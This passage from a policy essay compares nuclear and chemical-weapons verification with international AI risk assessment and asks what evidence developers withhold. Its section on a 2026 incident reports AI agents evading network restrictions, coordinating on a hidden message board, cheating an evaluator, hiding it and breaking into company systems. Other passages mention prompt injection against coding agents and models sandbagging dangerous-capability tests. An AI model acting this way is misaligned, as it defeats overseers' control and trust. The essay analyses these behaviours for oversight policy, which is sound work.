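It is also unclear what should count as an error. The IAEA's statement about safeguarded material in Iraq was correct as worded, but dangerously incomplete as an answer to what a neighbouring government wanted to know. An error rate would also give South Korea's fraction of a gram the same weight as Iraq's attempt to build a bomb. The OPCW never gave a clean conclusion on Syria's declaration, so the hidden bombs would count in the OPCW's favour even though it had failed to find them for more than a decade.

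The sites that inspectors have visited in Syria also cannot show how many of the others held weapons, because the OPCW sent its May 2026 team to high-priority places, where it had most reason to expect something. If a quarter of those turned out to be weapons sites, the proportion among the rest of the 100 or so would probably be lower. The OPCW's planned inventory of the whole programme should give a better answer, but only for Syria.

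The OPCW can use control samples to measure how often its laboratories make mistakes, but it can't set up a secret weapons programme to test whether its inspectors would detect one. Practice inspections are the nearest equivalent, and the OPCW's training in 2024 included negotiating access, collecting samples and interviewing witnesses. Such exercises can show whether a team would find a hidden laboratory after reaching the right site, but in Iraq, Libya and Syria the inspectors' difficulty was usually in reaching the right site.

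## What evidence do international AI assessments have, and what is withheld from them?

The IAEA and the OPCW have a legal right to receive declarations from the states that joined their treaties and to carry out inspections there. Two international bodies now assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), but neither has such a right. Both mainly review published research. Much of the most important evidence stays with the developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models.

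### Who writes the two assessments

The older one is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Bletchley, England, in 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a team of more than 100 experts who had full discretion over the content, although 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The experts also publish updates between editions, including one on how developers managed risk and where their technical protections still fell short (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

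Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied reviewers. A reviewer can correct a mistake about their employer's model but has no duty to mention a test result the employer has kept private.

The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives them the task of synthesising and analysing "existing research" in a yearly report and any shorter briefs they think necessary. They may consult outside experts informally. No clause lets them demand a document, question a company's staff or test a model. The Assembly encouraged companies to support the Panel with voluntary contributions, which must be public, but did not ask them for data. It also excluded military AI from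 the Panel's remit.

The Panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. According to the United Nations (2026), the first comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

The two assessments are less independent of each other than they look. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other. The Panel's members also cite the 2026 Safety Report when they describe how little outsiders can see of developers' safety tests, so the two assessments' statements on this point count as one finding.

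### What the Panel had to work with in July 2026

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists nearly 400 sources, including academic papers, official statistics and companies' own announcements. Much of its evidence about what AI can do comes from benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. One chart tracks the "best published score" on three of them. On FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The chart can't include models that companies have tested but not announced, so developers may have models that score higher.

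The Panel had to rely partly on a developer's own account when it described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group of organisations so they could repair their software, and withheld it from the public. The Panel cites Anthropic's announcement and a post by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla has its own records of those bugs, so its figures are good supporting evidence, but they don't show how often the model failed or raised false alarms.

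The Panel acknowledges that it depends on developers. Companies largely design the tests of their own models, and although the law requires some disclosures, government experts mainly get "the testing data that developers choose to share". The Panel writes that without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance that an AI model is safe depends largely on the developer's goodwill. Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too risky to release, and nobody outside verifies them. Outsiders cannot run some newer tests, such as reading a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, unless the developer gives them deeper access.

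The Panel's examples of evidence gaps are questions that science can't yet answer with confidence, such as how AI will affect jobs, or how far it could help private groups start a pandemic. Oddly, the examples don't include developers' private records. More access would help answer some of these questions, and the Panel suggests elsewhere that developers give national statisticians extra access so that they can measure AI's effect on productivity and wages. But no company's files could show what kinds of new work will exist in ten years.

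### What developers know that outsiders don't

Four kinds of internal evidence would matter most to an assessor:

| Evidence | What an assessor could learn | Commercial reason to withhold it | Danger in publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results on unreleased models | How far the best internal models are ahead of the public ones | Rivals would learn what is coming | Low for a score; high for a transcript in which a model helps design a pathogen |
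| Incident records | How often models break rules, and what stopped them | Lawsuits, reputation and customers' private data | High if a security hole is still open |
| Tests of protections against misuse | How easily a determined user can get round them | An unflattering comparison with rivals | High for a working method; low for a success rate |
| Records of internal use | How far staff rely on AI to build new models, and how closely they check its work | Research plans and methods | Mostly low, apart from details of security controls |

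The danger in publishing evidence usually comes from the details. The Panel reports that attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in material that the agents read. Publishing that figure warns users without giving them the text of an attack.

Evaluators increasingly keep their test questions private because a model may learn the answers during training if the questions become public, and its score would then be a poor measure of its ability. This reason is unrelated to trade secrets or weapons. But when the questions are private, outsiders can't judge whether they were any good.

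A company may want to hide an incident record because it contains a trade secret or dangerous information, or just because it is embarrassing or would help someone sue. An outsider who hears only that the record is "sensitive" can't tell which reason applies.

The Panel could offer little on companies' internal use of AI beyond a report that developers were using it to generate 75 per cent of their new code. That percentage doesn't show how carefully people check the code or what the AI can do without permission, which matter more for safety. The companies have records that bear on both questions.

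### How the facts about one incident came out

The Hugging Face incident of 2026 began during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* covers events between May and July. The agents got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

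The Panel published its preliminary report in the middle of this, warning that AI systems broke safety instructions "in laboratory settings" to avoid being shut down. It had no way of knowing that agents were breaking out of restrictions at a real company, and OpenAI may not have understood this yet either.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which has entries for July, August and September, that it first saw the breach mainly as a security issue. As it investigated further, it concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning methods their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. It also disclosed that most of the activity came from a "highly capable, internal-only research model", which outsiders had no chance to test beforehand.

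The other main account came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored the test. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) notes that the fuller details emerged only in the last week of August.

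The UN Panel then based its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026), on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The brief's immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

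The brief came out on 21 September, only weeks after the detailed accounts, which is fast for a UN body. But the Panel had no evidence of its own to compare with those accounts. If OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had all left out the same fact, the Panel could hardly have noticed.

### The argument over what the agents meant

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel's brief treated a company's failure of security and oversight as a mystery about the model. They think the agents did what anyone should expect from a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They also criticise the Panel as opaque.

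The Panel wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues object to reading motives into the agents' written reasoning and messages, which they say only reflect what is plausible given the training data and the context.

They are right to urge caution. The Panel had itself written in July that a model's stated reasoning is useful only if it accurately reflects what the model is doing. But agents' messages can be good evidence of coordination, because investigators can compare what an agent wrote with what it and the others did next. That comparison requires complete logs. Published excerpts are a poor substitute, because a sceptic may suspect that whoever selected them chose the most human-sounding lines.

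Tucker and colleagues would put more weight on corporate liability than on technical fixes. They could have emphasized more that liability helps with evidence, since a court can order a company to produce its records. But courts act after the harm and may keep commercially sensitive documents sealed.

### What private access costs the evaluator

An outside evaluator usually gets confidential evidence by agreement with the developer. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) describes the terms of one such agreement. OpenAI let METR read some of the model's reasoning, which ordinary users could not see in full, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR needed those answers because some kinds of training could have taught the model to hide its reasoning.

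In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this condition. The public got METR's test results, its judgement of the risk and the list of OpenAI's assurances, but not the internal records that would show whether those assurances were accurate. Readers also couldn't tell whether OpenAI's review had changed the report. An honest evaluator might accept such terms because it would otherwise see nothing, but a company with a veto over the report can block the findings that readers most need.

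Governments can put more pressure on AI companies. In *AISN #77*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that capability assessments could take place. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because it was worried about what they could do in cyberattacks.

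Officials were thus able to act on a model before most people could use it. The public learns much less about how officials decide. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House has announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but is not publishing it. Without the framework, someone who hears that a model has passed can't tell how hard the test was. There may be good reasons to hide particular cyber or weapons tests, but those reasons don't obviously apply to a general description of the method.

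Most other governments would struggle to use such access. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the leading models. For now, detailed evidence tends to reach a few capable states and specialist evaluators. International assessment bodies work from what those groups and the developers publish.

### Nobody has the whole record

An assessor with access to several developers' files could combine them and report, for example, how many serious incidents had occurred across the industry. Neither international assessment does this, because their job is to review existing evidence. Combined reporting is needed because, as the Panel's members point out in their brief, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

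The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, and the European Union will require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems on its market. Both could miss a research model that never leaves its developer. The databases can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed, and a model that only the company's staff use may not count as being on the market.

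Even figures that are harmless to publish are hard to combine. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has nearly a billion weekly users, and other companies give figures in the hundreds of millions, but the Panel found no provider that publishes a total comparable across platforms. Developers could supply anonymised summaries of how people use their models, but they have no common standard for preparing them, so an assessor couldn't reliably add one company's numbers to another's.

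### Promises of outside review

Several promises made since September 2026 could widen access. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment carries out a voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so some auditors may start before they have standards to measure the controls against. An auditor may well see more than the UN Panel can, but the public will benefit only if someone publishes the findings.

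On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The alerts could make incident records more complete, although Google and Meta, two of the largest developers, have not promised to send any.

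Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal gives the UN Panel no new powers. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms during the session that opens in September 2027, the next scheduled opportunity to give Panel members a right to see developers' data.

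## Which parts of the IAEA and OPCW practice would work for AI?

If governments gave an international body the right to read AI developers' files, it would have to decide, as the IAEA and the OPCW do, what to tell the public about evidence it can't publish. Some people who run AI companies already favour copying the IAEA. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn note in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind held up the agency as a guiding example, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has also compared AI with nuclear technology. Researchers have worked out in some detail how AI inspections might work, but have paid less attention to what the inspectors should publish.

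### What researchers and critics have said

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined treaties to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI. For each kind of treaty, the strongest inspection system in wide use had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors had missed secret programmes. Baker concluded that inspecting AI need be no harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed, if an agreement covered only training on thousands of specialised chips. To prepare, engineers would have to develop ways to inspect chips without revealing the owner's secrets, and governments would have to start with a limited system that they could strengthen quickly.

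The second preparation is based on the IAEA's history. The agency's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. They later expanded to cover all declared facilities and, after the discoveries in Iraq, undeclared ones. The agency could adopt some improvements by majority vote, but those that each state had to ratify took years longer. An AI body whose founding text listed exactly which records it could see would probably face similar delays whenever developers changed their methods.

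*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the IAEA's two tests of a declaration. Inspectors would check that a developer had used its computing power as declared, and that there were no undeclared uses or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the first three until engineers have done much more research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centres can often stand in for technology that doesn't exist yet.

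Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviewed 24 of the agency's tools and rated three in detail. A public database of news, research papers, company announcements and leaks ranked as the most feasible. It is modelled on an IAEA system that collects new items twice a day for analysts to sort by hand, but it would add almost no information from inside the companies. Extra voluntary reporting by developers came second. Confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre, the tool most like a nuclear declaration, came last because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

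Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear framework raises false expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, also complained that the comparison was distorting the debate. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that safeguards give confidence that nobody is diverting nuclear material, but doubts that the model suits AI. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises the objections that AI is intangible and that private firms dominate it. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because governments would struggle to control the technology's spread (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

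Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, is sceptical of global control of AI. In РИА Новости's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said it was almost impossible to understand what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone govern it as one thing. He preferred some common criteria and minimum guarantees from the leading companies, and compared this with the IAEA's work with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation.

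Private ownership is the weakest of these objections, since the OPCW already inspects competing chemical companies. The OPCW may be a better model for AI than the IAEA, although Baker's 2023 paper deals with nuclear treaties and Krawec's covers only the IAEA. The objection that AI is intangible is more serious, but it affects some of the two organizations' practices much more than others.

### A duty to declare

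States must declare their nuclear material, so an omission is itself a breach, and inspectors can challenge it without first proving that the state wanted a bomb. AI developers have no comparable duty to any international body. They may also fear that disclosure would help rivals who disclose nothing.

Governments had the same fear when they negotiated the NPT. Baker describes how nuclear-weapon states eased it by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. For AI, the leading American and Chinese developers would probably have to accept the same terms at the same time.

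National law could create part of the duty sooner. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents involving AI, as well as assessments of catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their models. The public can't obtain either through the state's open-records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents, using anonymised and combined information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the legislature as the recipient. California law therefore requires layered disclosure. An international panel could ask governments to share what they collect under such laws, but it would learn nothing about developers in countries without them.

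### Evidence the body gathers itself

The IAEA and the OPCW can check a declaration against their own samples, seals and measurements. Baker found no obvious AI counterpart to environmental sampling, since training a model leaves no physical residue that would reveal it.

An AI body could instead run its own tests on developers' models. This would be easier than testing chemicals in one respect, because a model can be copied exactly. The developer, the panel and an outside laboratory could each run the same test on their own copy, much as the OPCW splits a sample for separate analysis.

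Testing an AI model would also be harder than testing uranium, which gives the same reading whoever measures it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Testers would therefore need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, which only the developer has.

Experts would also have to agree on what the results meant. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear measurements, which trained specialists can check against objective standards. Researchers are trying to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence the whole field would accept as conclusive.

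### Something to count

The IAEA uses the significant quantity, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, as a unit for deciding how much checking is enough. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. Baker and colleagues compared six resources that developers need and found that high-end chips were both fairly specialised and bulky enough to track. Data and algorithms take up little space, while electricity and water have many other uses. Chips also come from few sources, so inspectors could start counting at the factory. The UN Panel reports that a single company has 80 per cent or more of the world market at several steps in the supply chain.

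A count of chips measures the effort put into a model better than the danger it poses. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors might prove a developer had obeyed a limit on computing power without showing that the limit reduced the risk. The right limit would also keep changing. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 20 years as it is now, but if developers needed half as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, a limit set today would be eight times too high after three years.

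Incidents are no easier to count. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which an assessor could reasonably record as one incident or 700. A panel could avoid choosing a single unit by publishing several measured rates, each for a named version of a test. When it introduced a harder version, it could keep running the old one for a year so that readers could still see a trend.

### Fixed wording

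The IAEA's standard sentences let readers compare states because the agency asks much the same question about each one. The UN Panel's mandate is instead to record scientific agreement and disagreement, and to inform policy without prescribing it. Its members broadly support their report, but none has to endorse every point. To write that a model posed "no unacceptable risk", they would have to decide what risk was acceptable, which is a decision for governments.

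Another argument for short verdicts is security. Baker and colleagues suggest that automated compliance tests could report only yes or no, since a longer output might leak code or training data. This makes sense for the machine that runs the test, but a public report could safely add the number of trials and how many the model failed.

A panel could use standard sentences to describe its evidence and leave the risk to ordinary prose. Four would cover most cases:

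- panel staff ran the test themselves
- panel staff watched the developer run it
- panel staff read the developer's records
- the panel relied on published information

Readers could then see whether access had improved since last year without the panel having to call any model safe.

A fifth sentence should say when an inquiry is still open. The IAEA had no such sentence in the 1990s, and its public statements left out its unanswered questions about South Korea's plutonium traces. Baker and colleagues describe how an investigation might begin with a request for clarification and escalate to a focused inspection, then to people reading the developer's code directly and, in an extreme case, to a demand to switch off computing clusters. A public statement could say which stage an inquiry had reached without revealing what prompted it.

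### Informed readers

Rival governments can catch mistakes in the treaty bodies' restricted reports, but restricted reports on AI would have fewer suitable readers. According to the UN Panel, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States and China accounted for 88 per cent of the total, so the governments best able to judge a restricted report would mostly be reading about their own companies or their main rival's. Neither government is likely to let the other's officials study its developers' records, and most other governments lack the necessary specialists.

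A standing panel of technical reviewers could partly check the conclusions of an AI assessment. Its members might come from universities, national testing institutes and countries without a leading developer, and they would need the right to publish dissents that revealed no confidential information. The panel should also publish its members' financial interests, because many people with the right skills have worked for a developer or may want to. Even so, it would be a weaker check than a hostile government with its own satellites.

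### Consent before release

States can block the publication of most details about their plants, but they must still admit inspectors. In a voluntary AI scheme, a developer could both refuse access and veto the report, as OpenAI could under its agreement with METR. The developer would then have more control than most states do.

A better precedent is the IAEA Board's decision to publish its reports on Iran without citing Iran's agreement. An AI panel could give a developer, say, 14 days to identify passages that reveal trade secrets or unpatched security holes. The developer could ask the panel to remove those passages but could not change the findings. The panel would then publish how many passages it removed and the type of reason for each.

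Inspectors can also avoid collecting some secrets. Under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, soft covers hid the front ends of missiles so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. AI testers could similarly put questions to a model on the developer's own computers, without being able to copy it.

### A yearly cycle

Yearly reports suit nuclear safeguards because building a reactor or an enrichment plant usually takes years, but AI changes faster. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows between threefold and eightfold in a year. An AI report published as late as the OPCW's report on 2024 would describe models that were already far behind the best.

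The Panel plans to update its findings during the year and to publish thematic briefs, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. A yearly report would still be useful for comparing developers, but a serious incident or the completion of a much more capable model should trigger a separate one. The IAEA similarly reports on Iran every quarter.

### One of five developers

Both treaty bodies sometimes report a problem without naming the state. This gives little anonymity when there are few candidates. Suppose an AI panel reports that agents at one of five developers escaped from their test environment during the year, and four of the developers have already published results showing no escapes. Anyone who believes those results knows that the escape happened at the fifth.

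Now suppose the IAEA reports undeclared nuclear material in one of 190 states, and four states have published clean results. That leaves 186 candidates. If readers have no other information, the chances are:

| Clean results already published | Chance for each remaining developer (of 5) | Chance for each remaining state (of 190) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.53% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.53% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.53% |
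| 4 | 100% | 0.54% |

Once the panel's report is out, each of the four developers has a strong reason to announce that it wasn't the one described, even if none of them had published anything beforehand. Customers will notice which company stays silent. The panel could forbid such announcements, but that would suppress the openness it was meant to encourage.

Outside knowledge can identify a company even sooner. Suppose only two developers have published clean results, which leaves C, D and E. Newspapers report that E stopped a training run that autumn, while C and D did not. Assume that a developer stops a run in 60 per cent of years with an escape and in 5 per cent of years without one. The probability of what the newspapers reported is then 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.54, if the escape was at E. It is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.019, if the escape was at C, and the same if it was at D. E's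 share of the total is 93 per cent.

The same kind of clue would reveal much less about states. In an average year, about nine innocent states out of 190 would show the same sign. If the guilty state showed it too, readers would have ten suspects, each with about a 6 per cent chance of being guilty.

Totals have a similar weakness. If the panel reports 11 incidents across the five developers, and four of them have published counts that add up to six, readers can work out that the fifth had five. Readers can do the same subtraction for the OPCW's unnamed possessor state. Rounding helps only a little, because a published range of "10 to 15" would still show that the fifth developer had between four and nine.

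Readers of California's first yearly report will be able to identify developers if only a few have sent in incidents. Waiting until a finding applies to several companies wouldn't prevent this. If a panel reports that a finding applies to three of five companies, readers can identify all three as soon as the other two publish clean results. An AI panel should therefore assume that readers will identify the developer. It would do better to name the company, after giving it time to reply and to repair any security hole, than to promise anonymity it can't provide.

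### Would a standard verdict be better than nothing?

Assessors now depend largely on what developers choose to release, so even a one-word answer from someone who had seen the confidential files would add information. A panel that wrote new prose every year could soften a judgement without most readers noticing. Fixed wording would make such changes hard to hide, as it did when the IAEA stopped drawing conclusions for states with the outdated small quantities protocol.

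The first argument against a compliance verdict for AI is that developers share no common rule to be judged against. The IAEA can report on compliance because states have accepted common obligations. If an AI panel instead certified compliance with each developer's own thresholds, the company with the laxest thresholds would pass most easily.

A short verdict also leaves out how likely the testers were to find a problem, so it reads the same whether the tests were strong or weak. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous ability and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests detect the ability 90 per cent of the time, a model with a clean result still has about a 1 per cent chance of having it (0.01/0.91). If they detect it only half the time, the chance is about 5 per cent (0.05/0.95).

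These objections are strong enough to rule out a certificate of safety for now, but they don't weaken the argument for access. Readers could still compare the panel's findings over time without a verdict, if the panel standardises how it describes its evidence. But limited access can be worse than none, because a developer could use the panel's name to advertise a model that the panel had barely seen.

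If governments later agree on a binding rule, such as a duty to test every model of a certain size before release, a separate body could decide whether the rule has been followed, while the scientific panel continues to explain the risks. This would resemble the division at the IAEA and OPCW between the staff who establish the facts and the governments that judge them.

### A report in three layers

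An AI panel could divide its evidence like this:

| Layer | Who reads it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Working file | Panel staff and the developer concerned | Model access, activity logs, test questions, full transcripts |
| Restricted report | The technical reviewers, and officials from governments that accept the confidentiality rules | Results for each developer, methods, failed or incomplete tests, full dissents |
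| Public report | Everyone | Named developers, the type of access, rates and numbers of trials, refusals, a summary of any dissent |

The public entry for an invented Company E might report that panel staff tested its strongest internal model for nine days. In 600 attempts, the model never left its test environment. Company E supplied activity logs for 41 weeks of the year and withheld the other 11, citing a lawsuit. Two of the seven reviewers thought the tests were too easy to support a conclusion about real use.

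This would take only a paragraph and would reveal no transcript or test question. A reader could work out that the true rate of escape under test conditions was probably below 3/600, or 0.5 per cent, and would know that this figure did not cover the missing 11 weeks. An IAEA-style sentence reporting "no indication" of an escape would describe the same facts, but a reader could not use it to estimate the rate or learn that 11 weeks were missing.

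The working file is the weakest point because the developer decides what goes into it. Panel staff can't ask to test an internal model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if they don't know it exists. IAEA inspectors had the same problem with Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha, but a developer could hide a model more easily, by running it on the same chips as its declared models.

The accounts of computing power that Baker and colleagues propose could narrow this gap. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which would provide 87.6 million chip-hours if they ran all year. If the developer's declared work adds up to 70 million, inspectors can ask about the remaining 17.6 million, equivalent to about 2,000 chips running all year. Repairs, idle time or an undeclared model might explain the difference. Power meters could help inspectors tell these explanations apart, although the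 sensors and methods for doing this reliably still need development.

Whistleblower programmes could help sooner, since Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple and ready to use. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A legal duty to list every large model, with penalties for leaving one out, would give employees a clear violation to report. Until developers have that duty, the panel should publish, beside each company's test results, the share of its computing power that inspectors could match to declared work, even if that share is low.
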